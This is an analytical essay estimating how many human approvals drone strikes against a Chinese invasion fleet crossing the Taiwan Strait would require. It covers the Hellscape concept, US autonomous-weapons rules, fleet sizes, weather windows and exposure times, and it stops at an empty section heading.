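# Human approval and the number of drone strikes needed to stop a Chinese landing on Taiwan

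## The invasion, the drone defence and what human approval means

The Chinese Communist Party has claimed Taiwan, a self-governing island democracy, since 1949 and has not ruled out taking it by force. To do so, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would have to carry an army across the Taiwan Strait by ship. American officers and analysts have proposed attacking that fleet with as many as tens of thousands of drones. Many attacks would take place in the few hours when the ships are within reach, and somebody would have to approve them. Whether people could approve each attack individually or would have to approve attacks in advance depends on how many targets there are, how long they stay exposed, how many weapons each one takes and what counts as approval.

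### The Strait and the phases of an invasion

The Strait is about 170 km (106 miles) wide, according to *Hellscape for Taiwan*, by Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Few beaches on Taiwan's western shore have room for a large landing force, so the defender knows roughly where the ships must arrive, if not when.

Wargames of the invasion tend to have three phases, starting with bombardment. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect it to open in space and cyberspace, with attacks to blind Taiwan's satellites, cut its digital networks and jam satellite navigation. Thousands of air and missile strikes on aircraft, ships, missile launchers, radars and headquarters would soon follow. This would make it harder for a person to approve each later drone strike, because the links that would carry the approvals are among the first things the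 PLA attacks. The two analysts advise Taiwan to hide and survive during this phase and to save its drones.

In the second phase, the fleet crosses and lands. The large amphibious ships would stop well offshore, beyond the range of many of Taiwan's coastal weapons, and send landing craft and helicopters the rest of the way while airborne troops dropped behind the beaches. By one estimate, the Chinese navy's own amphibious ships can carry 19,000 troops at once, so they would have to make several trips. Damaging a ship early therefore helps the defender more than damaging it late. A ship under repair for several days misses its next crossings, which gives the defender much of the benefit of sinking it. Military writers call such damage a mission kill.

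In the third phase, the breakout, the PLA fights its way off the beaches and marches on Taipei through mountain passes, over rivers and into dense city streets, supplied partly by requisitioned civilian ships. Drones would matter there too, but as part of a land war that could last for weeks. The hours when approvals might pile up come earlier, in the second phase.

### Hellscape

For nearly two decades American analysts have urged Taiwan to adopt a "porcupine" defence, which relies on many small, mobile, hidden weapons instead of a few expensive ships and jets. Hellscape applies that idea with cheap drones.

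Accounts of the name's origin differ. Pettyjohn and Campbell credit Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, who spoke in June 2024 of turning the Strait into "an unmanned hellscape". Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, a note for the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute, dates the first use to August 2023 and attributes it to Paparo's command, without naming an officer. Also in August 2023, the Pentagon unveiled Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable uncrewed systems. The earlier date is probably right, because Easton's note is a study of how the Chinese military received the term, and Paparo's 2024 remark is consistent with the term having been used before. Paparo would then have popularised an existing term.

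The name Hellscape also refers to two different plans. In Paparo's, the US floods the Strait with uncrewed systems to buy time for its other forces to arrive. Pettyjohn and Campbell object that US forces not already stationed on Taiwan would need long-range drones, which are expensive and therefore few. They instead propose Hellscape as a plan for Taiwan to defend itself, though the means for it do not yet exist. Their later article, *Hellscape Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), puts Taiwan's drone output at roughly 10,000 a year, against an official target of 180,000 for 2028.

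Their plan divides the water into four layers, and the attacks grow denser towards the shore.

**80 to 40 km offshore.** Underwater drones strike first, then drone boats, long-range one-way attack drones, decoys and cruise missiles. They are meant to disrupt the fleet's timetable, use up its defensive missiles and damage what ships they can. The planners assume heavy jamming, so these weapons must navigate and find a ship by themselves. Rough knowledge of the fleet's position, speed and heading would be enough to launch them. Some underwater drones would let the first vessels pass so that they might hit a more valuable one, much like a mine with a ship counter. The drone boats would look for targets inside kill boxes, bounded areas in which weapons may attack without separate approval.

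**Between 40 and 5 km out**, the large ships stop and launch their landing craft. Sea mines slow the craft and force them into channels, where medium-range attack drones hit them in salvos from several directions. Anti-aircraft missiles loiter overhead to intercept the helicopters.

The landing craft cover the last 5 km in about ten minutes, at about 30 km/h. The defenders can now see them with the naked eye. Small teams fly first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, and fire laser-guided rockets and short-range missiles. Simple terminal guidance that locks on to an image of the target would let a drone finish its attack after the radio link fails.

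**The beach.** Mines block the exits while drones and direct fire work on the troops who have got ashore.

The later article places the start of the outer layer 113 km from the mainland and 80 km from Taiwan. These distances add up to 193 km, which is more than the width the article gives for the Strait. If the layer starts 80 km from Taiwan, the fleet would enter it about 90 km into a 170 km crossing.

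### Counting approvals

A target is a ship, landing craft, amphibious vehicle or aircraft of the invasion force that the defender wants to disable. An engagement is an attack on one target, however many drones are used. If the defenders send fifteen one-way attack drones against a landing craft on its final run, that is one engagement. An approval is a person's decision to permit an attack. This term causes difficulty because an approval can cover one weapon, one target, one salvo, or an area for a set time.

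If an officer has to release every drone separately, attacking the craft takes fifteen approvals. If the officer releases them in salvos of five, it takes three. If the officer picks out the craft and leaves the rest to the drone team, it takes one. If a commander declared that stretch of water a kill box an hour earlier, before the craft came into view, it takes no further approval, because that decision covers every craft that enters the box before the time runs out. "A person approved the strike" can describe all four arrangements, because "the strike" can mean one drone, one salvo, the attack on one craft or every attack in the kill box.

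The kill box is a form of pre-delegation, which is permission given before the fight for weapons or junior units to attack anything that meets set conditions. It matters a good deal whether people or weapons receive that permission. A drone team on a rooftop attacks without asking anyone, but its members still look at the craft and judge whether it meets the conditions. A drone with the same permission makes that check with a camera and software, yet a count of approvals would record zero in both cases.

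The approver does not have to be the pilot, so one officer can approve attacks by fifteen pilots flying fifteen drones. A pilot who has the authority to approve an attack does so by steering the drone into the craft, which adds little to the flying time. In the last 5 km, every first-person-view drone has a pilot anyway, so the defence could run short of pilots before it runs short of approvers.

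### The American rules

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons by whether a person selects the target.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon is one intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may also find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target. An *autonomous* weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon is a subtype that can begin an engagement without waiting for the operator's consent, but is built so that the operator can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026)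 explains that semi-autonomous weapons roughly match what public debate calls "human in the loop", and operator-supervised ones "human on the loop".

The Pentagon's examples of a "specific target group" include a particular flotilla of enemy vessels. An operator who selects one flotilla and releases a hundred drones at it has therefore used a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the operator made only one selection and nobody chose which drone would hit which ship. A general class of targets does not qualify as a specific target group, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. A drone with orders to attack any ship it meets inside a kill box would thus seem to count as autonomous.

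It is unclear how long targets selected as a group still count as one. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive leaves open whether the swarm may find and attack them one by one. The problem would be worse in the Strait, because Pettyjohn and Campbell want the first attacks to scatter the fleet. The better those attacks work, the less the later drones can rely on an operator's earlier selection of a flotilla.

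The directive also excludes two kinds of weapon relevant to Hellscape. The first is mines, which have attacked ships for well over a century without anyone approving the attack at the time. The second is munitions that an operator guides by hand, a category that seems to include first-person-view drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target.

Where the directive applies, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately flexible, because the right level changes with the weapon and the setting. It does not require a person to control the weapon throughout or to approve every engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and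 International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, makes this point about the original 2012 directive, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text keeps that approach. Commanders and operators can meet the requirement by using their judgment about where, when and against what to release a weapon, provided the weapon completes its engagements within the area and time the commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or requests further instructions.

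The directive does require a review, in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels or drones against incoming materiel. Drones sent to find and attack an invasion fleet don't fit the exemption for defensive weapons well, so a US version of Hellscape with fully autonomous drones would probably need the review or the waiver. Once a weapon has passed the review, the directive doesn't require a set number of approvals for its use.

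The same drone can also fall into either category. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. A change of orders could remove that step without any change to the drone.

These rules bind only American forces. Taiwan's commanders would follow Taiwan's rules when using its drones, and in their case the directive provides only definitions.

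The directive may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what safeguards would accompany a revision that limited commanders' and operators' use of their own judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but as of December 2026 the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the latest public text is still that of 25 January 2023. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing it.

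### From targets to approvers

The load on the people who approve follows from a short chain: the number of targets, the time in which the defender must attack them, the weapons each target takes, the approvals per hour that result, and the approvers needed to give them. In symbols, let *N* be the number of targets, *w* the weapons per target, *k* the weapons that one approval covers and *T* the hours available. Then

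approvals per hour = (*N* × *w*) ÷ (*k* × *T*)

If each approval takes *m* minutes, and approvers spend a share *u* of their time on decisions (their utilisation), then

approvers needed = (approvals per hour × *m*) ÷ (60 × *u*)

The value of *u* has to stay below 1 because requests arrive unevenly, and a queue builds up when an approver has no free time. A target that survives its first attack is counted again in *N*.

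To illustrate the arithmetic with round numbers, suppose the defence sends fifteen drones at each of 100 landing craft over two hours, each approval takes one minute, and approvers work at 80 per cent utilisation. If every drone needs its own approval, the defence needs 750 approvals an hour and sixteen approvers, but one approval per craft reduces that to 50 an hour and two approvers. The formula does not apply to kill boxes, where the number of decisions depends on how many boxes there are and how often commanders renew them.

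The number of approvers needed depends as much on timing as on whether approval is given per drone or per craft. If the same 100 craft covered the last 5 km together in ten minutes, and the defenders held every decision until then, they would need 188 approvers for one approval per drone, or 13 for one approval per craft.

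## What would be in the water: targets, decoys and civilian ships

The formula for approvals starts with *N*, the number of targets. Published estimates of the invasion fleet run from about a hundred ships to many thousands of boats, mainly because analysts disagree about how far China could use civilian vessels. *N* is smaller than the fleet on any of these estimates, since a landing can fail while many of its ships are still afloat. The defenders will also see vessels that carry no troops, and each one may use up a drone or require a decision about whether to strike it.

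### The navy's own ships

The Chinese navy had 57 major amphibious ships in 2022, according to *Hedging with Humility* by Phillips-Levine, Cregge and Fox (2022). The total has probably grown only slowly since then. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) reports no sign that the navy is adding many tank landing ships or medium landing craft.

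In *Target Taiwan*, a study for the think tank Defense Priorities, Goldstein (2025) estimates that these ships could land about 20,000 troops in a first wave, close to the earlier figure of 19,000. Both figures fit the Pentagon's judgement that the PLA "almost certainly" lacks the conventional lift for a large-scale assault. The Pentagon expects the landing force to draw on the army's six amphibious brigades and four of the marines' eight brigades. If each brigade has about 5,000 people, moving all ten would mean carrying about 50,000, which would take about two and a half full trips even if no ships were lost.

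Warships would escort the transports. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite more than 140 major surface combatants, but that is the whole navy, and many of those ships would be watching for American forces east of Taiwan or guarding other coasts. The most Chinese vessels the U.S. Department of Defense reported around Taiwan on any one day in 2024 was 34, during an October exercise that simulated a blockade. An invasion would surely draw more, and 50 escorts in the Strait seems a reasonable assumption. The defenders may want to hit some of the escorts because these ships shoot down drones, but sinking an escort doesn't by itself stop any soldiers from landing.

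The number of targets also depends on where the defenders attack. China's newest amphibious ships carry air-cushioned landing craft and as many as 60 amphibious armoured vehicles, and the Type 075 carries up to 30 helicopters. Each ship is one target until it stops and launches them. If all 20,000 troops went ashore in vehicles and boats that held ten each, the defenders would face 2,000 targets instead of 57, or about 35 per ship. An attack that disables a full transport 60 km out would therefore stop about as many troops as 35 successful attacks on vehicles and boats in the last 5 km.

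### Ferries and civilian landing craft

In August 2025 the PLA rehearsed an invasion on the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan. *Everything Everywhere All At Once* (Wang, Bernardo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the exercise hour by hour from commercial satellite images. It shows the PLA landing at three sites at once, which no observer had seen it do before. The sites spanned about 360 km, roughly the distance from Taipei in the north of Taiwan to Kaohsiung in the south. Troops practised among beach barriers and fish-farm structures like those on Taiwan's western shore, and used a floating causeway to unload ships.

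Civilian landing craft tanks, cargo ships with an open deck and a ramp, put military vehicles straight onto the sand. The China Maritime Studies Institute's *Flooding the Zone* (2026) explains that earlier exercises had used these ships only to carry vehicles from port to port, as if the PLA had already captured a harbour. A defender could once have expected to meet them late in the invasion, but should now count them in the first crossing.

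But the rehearsal was small. StratNews Global reported that satellite images showed 12 civilian ships, six car ferries and six deck cargo ships, landing vehicles near Jiesheng in Guangdong province. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, August 29, 2025* (2025) reported that seven ferries had left their usual routes for the coast of Fujian, probably to join the exercise. Together, the two reports cover at most 19 different ships.

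The main dispute about the size of the fleet is whether civilian ships make up for the navy's shortage of amphibious ships. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once led US forces in the Pacific, has argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China cannot conquer Taiwan and probably won't be able to soon. He considers the shortage the limiting factor and cites the Pentagon's judgement in support. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China’s Military*, replies that the Pentagon's next sentence describes the navy's training with civilian ferries, which may be a way around the shortage. Crews have launched amphibious armoured vehicles from modified ferries at sea. China has also built self-propelled bridges that let ferries unload without a port, and it has many civilian landing craft. Shugart concludes that China may already have a credible path to success, but he does not claim that an invasion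 would succeed.

Michael Pietrucha, another sceptic, had earlier called the civilian fleet next to useless in the assault itself, partly because he doubted that the PLA could coordinate its own services, let alone civilian crews. Phillips-Levine and colleagues answered that ferries had often launched assault boats and fighting vehicles in exercises. They added that the capacity of China's shipyards may matter more than the size of today's fleet. The US Navy had no amphibious ships in commission in December 1941 and more than 2,500 of them 45 months later.

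The PLA's exercises have largely shown that ferries can take part in an assault. They are weaker evidence that hundreds of civilian ships could cross together under fire, because nobody has seen the PLA try it. A fair estimate would include ferries and civilian landing craft in numbers a few times larger than the PLA has rehearsed with, but not every ship on China's shipping register.

### Small boats and helicopters

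Goldstein goes much further than Shugart. He thinks that the PLA could land infantry first, and infantry can cross in almost anything that floats. Tanks and other armour would follow once the PLA held some small harbours. Most analysts assume that the first wave must bring armour, which only large ships and special landing craft can put ashore. Goldstein thinks it~could wait because western Taiwan is a narrow, built-up strip where aircraft, missiles and drones could do much of what tanks would do.

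Goldstein counts about 500 coast guard ships, more than 250 army patrol boats and landing craft, over 5,000 merchant ships and more than 400,000 fishing vessels that China could draw on. Fishing boats have crews who know rough water, holds large enough for soldiers, and winches that can lower small boats over the side. Each small boat might carry eight to ten soldiers, and Goldstein suggests that China could use tens of thousands of these boats. Ferries, by comparison, are few, large and fairly easy to hit with anti-ship missiles.

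The plan has weaknesses, several of which Goldstein concedes. Small boats sink easily when hit, their civilian skippers have no combat training, and China has never held an exercise with them on anything like this scale. The plan also depends on China's leaders being willing to accept very heavy casualties. If they are not, Goldstein expects China either not to invade or to invade more conventionally, with large ships and armour.

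Much of Goldstein's case rests on the price of missiles, since nobody would want to spend an expensive anti-ship missile on ten soldiers. But a defence with tens of thousands of cheap one-way attack drones could afford to attack small boats. The difficulty would then be finding, choosing and approving so many targets. The armada Goldstein describes is therefore the hardest case for human approval, though one of the easier ones for the weapons.

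China could also land troops by helicopter. In Goldstein's model, it sends 750 of its nearly 900 suitable helicopters, each carrying 15 soldiers. They make three trips on the first day and lose a fifth of the remaining aircraft on each trip. About 22,000 soldiers arrive, slightly more than the navy's amphibious ships can carry at once. The defenders would face 750 flights on the first trip, 600 on the second and 480 on the third, or 1,830 in a day. CSIS was more doubtful about the helicopters' range and thought such an assault threatened only the far west of the island. The three cases at the end of this section count only vessels, because defenders would mostly use anti-aircraft missiles against helicopters.

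Goldstein's list and Blair's argument contradict each other less than they appear to, because they address different questions. Blair asks whether China can land an army with armour, keep it supplied and then hold the island. Goldstein asks how many soldiers could reach the shore in the first days, and assumes that the United States stays out.

### How many vessels the defenders must disable

The best public evidence on how many losses an invasion can withstand comes from a wargame that CSIS ran 24 times and published in January 2023. The Chinese landing fleet had 96 vessels, including large ferries. Goldstein, citing the CSIS report, says that Taiwan sank 16 per cent of them, or about 15, when it fought alone. Those losses did not stop the landing, and Chinese troops got ashore in every run of the game, including those in which the United States fought.

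American help greatly raised the losses. Phillips-Levine and colleagues, one of whom took part, wrote after the early rounds that the Chinese surface fleet often lost about 150 ships in four weeks to Taiwan's missiles, American submarines, and long-range weapons from bombers and aircraft based in Japan. If the landing fleet in those rounds also had 96 vessels, at least 54 of the lost ships were outside it, presumably mostly escorts. China still gained a foothold each time, and in one round it landed more than 30 battalions in under three weeks. But the loss of transports limited how many troops it could land and supply, and in a few rounds it held part of the island but could not take Taipei.

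These losses came too late to prevent a landing, though they could still prevent a conquest. The Hellscape planners want to inflict them earlier, on the first crossing, with weapons that CSIS's players did not have in quantity. A simple calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose the fleet can carry *C* troops per crossing and loses a share *p* of its ships on each approach, before they unload. The first crossing delivers *C*(1 − *p*) troops, the second *C*(1 − *p*)², and so on. If China doesn't replace its losses, all the crossings together deliver

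total troops landed = *C* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

At a loss rate of 20 per cent, which Goldstein assumes for several parts of the invasion, the fleet eventually lands four full loads. Goldstein cites Chinese sources that seem to plan for casualties of between 15 and 35 per cent. Even at 35 per cent, if ships are lost at the same rate as troops, the fleet lands almost two loads. At 50 per cent it lands one load in total, however many trips it makes. The navy's own ships would then land about 20,000 soldiers over the whole campaign, compared with the 104,000 active-duty troops in Taiwan's army.

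The cases below thus use half the transports as the threshold, which is defensible but easy to dispute. The threshold would be higher if China replaced sunken ferries from its merchant fleet. Panic, lost equipment or the death of a commander might also stop a landing well before half the ships were out of action. A mission kill, which disables a ship without sinking it, counts in full if the ship was still loaded when hit and repairs keep it out of the later crossings.

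The number of strikes needed also depends on which vessels the defenders hit. If an armada carried 150,000 soldiers, about the number that landed in Normandy on 6 June 1944, the navy's 57 ships would carry 20,000 of them. By Goldstein's figures, 300 coast guard ships with 100 soldiers each and 200 army craft with 80 each would carry another 46,000. If the other 84,000 travelled in fishing boats, 40 to a boat, they would need 2,100 boats. To stop half the soldiers by hitting vessels at random, the defenders would have to disable about 1,330 of the 2,657 vessels. If they could hit the fullest vessels first, about 780 would be enough. With a person or a computer that could tell a crowded ship from a nearly empty one, the defenders would therefore need about 550 fewer successful attacks.

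The PLA's unloading equipment may offer a shorter list of targets. Most ferries need a causeway, a bridge or a captured port to unload vehicles ashore. China has built barges for this purpose, between 110 and 185 metres long, which stand on legs driven into the seabed. Disabling a group of these could strand the cargo of many ferries, but it would do little against the first wave, which arrives in vehicles and craft that need no pier.

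### Decoys, militia and bystanders

The PLA has reason to send many decoys, because every drone that hits an empty hull is one fewer to use against the transports. A barge with radar reflectors can look like a landing ship to a simple sensor, and the hulls cost little because China has so many old boats.

The maritime militia is better suited to acting as a decoy than any purpose-built vessel. Its members are civilian mariners, mostly fishermen, whom the PLA and coast guard train and can call up. It had more than 5,000 ships, according to Chinese data from 2015. The U.S. Department of Defense says the militia may scout, create obstacles and carry supplies in wartime, and Phillips-Levine and colleagues found that Chinese military writers also give it the task of deception. From the air, a militia boat sent only to get in the way looks much like one with 40 soldiers in its hold, and even an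 approver with good video may not be able to tell them apart. The risk of mistakes grows when the boat belongs to a fisherman with no part in the war.

Uncrewed craft could make up the first wave. On 13 July 2026 the Ukrainian military released a video of an uncrewed boat landing a ground vehicle with a remote-controlled machine gun on a beach. Kerg (2026), in *The First Waves of Amphibious Assault Will Be Unmanned*, expects landings of this kind to reach the size of a brigade or more within one or two years. That is a bold forecast to draw from one boat and one vehicle, although China could certainly build such craft in quantity. The defenders would have to deal with armed robots on the beach because they are dangerous, but the attacker could lose hundreds of them without losing a soldier, and drones used to destroy them would not be available against the troops behind. Mines on the beach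 would be a cheaper way to stop the robots.

The number of neutral merchant ships is the hardest to estimate, though it would very likely fall before the crossing. The Strait is a busy shipping lane in peacetime, but the bombardment would start before the fleet sailed, and shipowners and insurers would want their vessels out of the way. How many left in time would depend on the warning. Some analysts expect a year or more of visible preparation and others two to four weeks, while Goldstein thinks that China might cut the warning to hours by loading its ships while the missiles were already falling. Weeks of warning would leave only a few stragglers, but if there were only hours, the fleet might sail among foreign ships that had not yet cleared the Strait.

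### Three cases

The low case uses the CSIS landing fleet of 96 vessels, rounded to 100. The middle case adds 200 army craft and 100 civilian ferries and landing craft, about five times the number of civilian ships reported in the August 2025 exercise. The high case adds 300 coast guard ships and the 2,100 fishing boats of the Normandy-sized armada. All three include 50 escorts. The middle case seems the most likely, because it relies on methods the PLA has rehearsed, on a plausibly larger scale.

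The figures for other vessels are rougher. The low case is 100 stragglers, fishing boats and decoys. The middle case is 1,000, a fifth of the number of ships the militia had in 2015. The high case is 5,000, just over 1% of China's fishing vessels.

In the high case, disabling half the transports would still let about 75,000 soldiers ashore on the first crossing, so a threshold of half favors the defenders. The vessel counts in all the cases are for the crossing itself, before the large ships launch their landing craft. Defenders who waited until after the launch would have many more targets, which might come in waves of about 20.

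The last row assumes that the defenders cannot tell transports from anything else. To disable half the transports, they would then have to disable about half of everything afloat, which is two and a half to four times as many vessels.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transports | 100 | 400 | 2,800 |
| Vessels crossing, with escorts | 150 | 450 | 2,850 |
| Vessels that must be disabled | 50 | 200 | 1,400 |
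| Other vessels present | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Vessels to disable if all look alike | 125 | 725 | 3,900 |

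## How much time the weather and the crossing allow

The formula for approvals divides the number of targets by *T*, the hours available. *T* comes from exposure, the time one ship spends within reach of the defenders' weapons. This can be short, since a landing craft covers the last 5 km in about ten minutes. People who write about an invasion often mention a "window", which can also mean two longer periods. The season, the part of the year in which a landing is feasible, lasts months. A weather window, in which wind and waves permit a landing, lasts hours or, if it is a good one, days. The weather still matters because it affects how many ships have to cross together and how soon they can come back.

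### The season

From about October to March, the northeast monsoon blows down the Strait and raises steep seas. Summer brings typhoons, and fog is common in spring. *Floating piers and sinking hopes* (2024), published by The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, counts six typhoons in an average year. It also repeats the best-known estimate of which months suit a crossing, from Ian Easton's book *The Chinese Invasion Threat*, which gives only April and October "good suitability". War on the Rocks' *A Strait Too Far* (2023) attributes a broader estimate to Easton, with one window from March to May and another in September and October. April and October may be the best months in those two windows.

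Wind records support April much better than October as a month for a landing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Weather Windows for Offshore Wind in the Taiwan Strait*, studied when crews could work safely on wind farms off Taiwan's west coast. They used hourly winds from 1960 to 2024 from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model. They counted the 12-hour periods in which the wind 100 metres above the sea stayed below 12 metres per second. From April to September, typically more than 40 of the 60 periods in a 30-day month qualified, over twice as many as in winter.

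Summer was the calmest season, even counting the hours when typhoons were blowing. That counts against a rule that excludes June, July and August. The best argument for the rule is that an invasion force must be supplied for weeks after the first landing, and a typhoon in the second week could strand the troops already ashore. But forecasters can usually predict a typhoon several days ahead, and the PLA could sail just after one had passed.

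An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2023) went further, arguing that typhoons now stay away from Taiwan, so summer protects it less than it once did. Later events have weakened that argument. According to *How typhoons and extreme weather could undermine Taiwan Strait combat readiness* (2026), a South China Morning Post report republished by Malaysia's The Star, typhoons cut short parts of Taiwan's annual Han Kuang exercise in 2023 and 2024, and another drew troops away to disaster relief as the 2025 exercise began.

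Other analysts also treat the seasonal limit as flexible. *Island Blitz*, a campaign analysis from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), has Chinese planners choose summer for its tides and their conscripts' readiness. Its scenario is deliberately severe, so it is better evidence that a summer invasion is plausible than that Beijing prefers one. Christopher Sharman, director of the China Maritime Studies Institute, said in the article republished by The Star that better PLA equipment may have eased some seasonal constraints without removing the physical difficulties. Sherri Goodman, a former Pentagon official, said that larger ships and better logistics could widen a weather window but not eliminate it.

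The PLA could also choose a month with bad weather to achieve surprise. *Foggy With a Chance of Surprise Attack* (Easton, 2025) describes Chinese manuals that urge officers to use deception and unconventional approaches. One of the PLA's standard case studies is its surprise landing on the Yijiangshan islands in January 1955, in the middle of the winter monsoon. But those islands are close to the mainland, and a short trip between gales is much easier than a 170 km crossing that ships must repeat.

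Conditions in the Strait also change over the years. A Chinese study from 2020 found that winds and waves there grew significantly between 1988 and 2017. But Wang and colleagues found that the summers of 2018 to 2024 were among the calmest in their record, and the Decembers among the windiest. Both findings could be true if most of the increase came in winter. El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, tends to weaken the winter monsoon over the Strait and make summers rougher, so the best months for a crossing may differ from year to year.

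The evidence suggests that the main season for a landing runs from April to September, with interruptions by typhoons, and that every other month has some usable days.

### What landing craft can bear

The wind-farm threshold allows waves that are too high for a landing. Waves are 0.5 to 1.25 metres high in sea state 3 and 1.25 to 2.5 metres high in sea state 4. American planners have generally treated sea state 3 as about the limit for landing craft and floating causeways. The PLA's limits are less well known, and some of its craft may handle higher waves, so the 1.25-metre limit used here is an assumption that the reader can change.

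A wind of 12 metres per second at a height of 100 metres is roughly 9 metres per second near the surface, which can raise waves of about two metres if it blows for long enough over open water. For waves to stay below 1.25 metres, the surface wind would have to be about 7 metres per second (14 knots) or less. Landing craft would therefore have fewer usable periods than wind-farm crews in every month. The months should still rank in the same order, because the monthly counts followed almost the same pattern (correlation above 0.98) when Wang and colleagues added a limit on wave height.

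Conditions at the beach can be worse than offshore. Swell from a distant typhoon can produce heavy surf on a day with little wind. Much of Taiwan's western shore is also flat, so at low tide a loaded craft may ground a long way from dry land. High tide comes about every twelve and a half hours. If craft could land only within three hours of high tide, they would have two six-hour periods a day, even in calm seas. Hovercraft and amphibious vehicles depend less on the tide.

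The shortage of beaches limits how many craft can land together. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect assault waves of about 20 landing craft, a figure from a 2009 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The beaches are shallow and have few exits, so troops must clear the beach before the next wave arrives. If they are slow, the craft behind them have to wait offshore, as some did at Normandy.

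Goldstein thinks the PLA could get round this limit by spreading out, landing infantry from small boats at minor harbours, improvised docks and stretches of coast where tanks could not land. More boats could then land at once, and the defenders would have more places to watch. But an open boat carrying ten soldiers probably needs calmer water than a landing craft, so the PLA would have fewer days on which it could land.

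### How long a weather window has to last

A single landing needs less than half a day of good weather. If the large ships sail at 15 knots (about 28 km/h) and stop 20 km from Taiwan, they reach that point in 5.4 hours. Their landing craft then take 43 minutes to reach the beach at the same speed, an hour to unload (a RAND assumption), and another 43 minutes to return. Two such trips keep the ship waiting for about five hours. The landing therefore ends a little more than ten hours after the fleet sets out, not counting the time needed to form up and load the craft.

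One crossing would not land a large enough force, though. McVann (2026), in *The Three Nevers*, estimates that the navy can carry about 21,000 troops per crossing, which is close to the earlier estimates, along with the equipment of one heavy brigade. Modified ferries could raise the equipment capacity to about three brigades. Taiwan has seven combined-arms brigades and 20 reserve infantry brigades, though it could not bring all of them to the landing site. The Pentagon expects ten Chinese brigades to take part. The navy's own ships would need three crossings to land their troops, and those crossings could bring the equipment of only three heavy brigades.

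Sailing home takes another 5.4 hours. If loading the next troops takes 12 hours, which is a guess, each ship can start a new crossing about every 28 hours. The third load would then be ashore roughly 66 hours after the first ships sailed, so the PLA would need almost three days of low waves, or six of the 12-hour periods in a row, to land it. Runs that long are probably common in summer. In winter the monsoon comes in surges, and the gaps between them may often last only a day or two.

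William Fox and Roderick Lee, whose research The Diplomat (2024) summarises, find that Chinese strategists regard control of the air and sea as a precondition for landing. A good weather window could therefore pass while the PLA was still hunting for missile launchers. The Allies had a related difficulty at Normandy in June 1944, when they needed a suitable tide and moon as well as tolerable weather. A storm delayed the landing by a day, and two weeks later another storm wrecked one of their two artificial harbours.

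A short delay can therefore set the attacker back by much more than the hours lost. McVann argues that Taiwan only has to break the sequence of landing, reinforcing and supplying the invasion force, not destroy it. If mines and drones held up the second crossing by twelve hours and the wind then rose, the troops from the first crossing might spend several days ashore alone. Taiwan would then need fewer successful attacks than the threshold of half the transports implies.

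### Hours of exposure

Exposure time is distance divided by speed. Troopships, ferries and fishing boats travel at different speeds, so a convoy that stays together moves at the speed of its slowest ship. The table uses the layers of the Hellscape plan and assumes nothing stops or slows the ships.

| Stretch of water | 12 knots | 15 knots | 20 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Strait, 170 km | 7.6 hours | 6.1 hours | 4.6 hours |
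| Outer layer, 40 km | 1.8 hours | 1.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Middle layer, 35 km | 1.6 hours | 1.3 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Last 5 km | 13.5 minutes | 10.8 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

At 15 knots a vessel passes through all three layers in just under three hours. Pettyjohn and Campbell give hovercraft a top speed of 60 knots, at which they cover the last 5 km in 2.7 minutes.

The defenders have longer to attack the fleet than to attack any one ship in it. If the vessels sail in a column 30 km long, two and a half hours pass between the first one entering the outer layer and the last one leaving it. Ships that stop give the defenders more time. A large ship that waits 20 km out for its landing craft, as in the example above, spends about nine hours of each round trip within 80 km of Taiwan. For much of that time, however, it is partly or wholly empty, and sinking it does not stop the soldiers who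 have already left.

If mines cut a landing craft's speed from 15 knots to 5, the 20 km run to the beach would take over two hours instead of 43 minutes. After landing, the craft sits still for about an hour while it unloads. Drone teams could hit it more easily there than on the water, but they would have to hit it before it lands, or very soon after, to catch the troops on board.

Taiwan could also start attacking earlier. McVann gives its coastal anti-ship missiles a range of 75 to 93 miles (about 120 to 150 km), so they could reach a ship moving at 15 knots for 4.3 to 5.4 hours of its crossing. The long-range drones in the Hellscape plan would fly at least 300 km, but Pettyjohn and Campbell begin the attacks at 80 km, where most anti-aircraft missiles on the mainland can no longer protect the fleet and the drones still have enough fuel to take indirect routes and search for targets. Attacking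 over the whole Strait would add up to 3.2 hours and spread the decisions out, but it would send drones into better-defended water.

### Peaks and lulls

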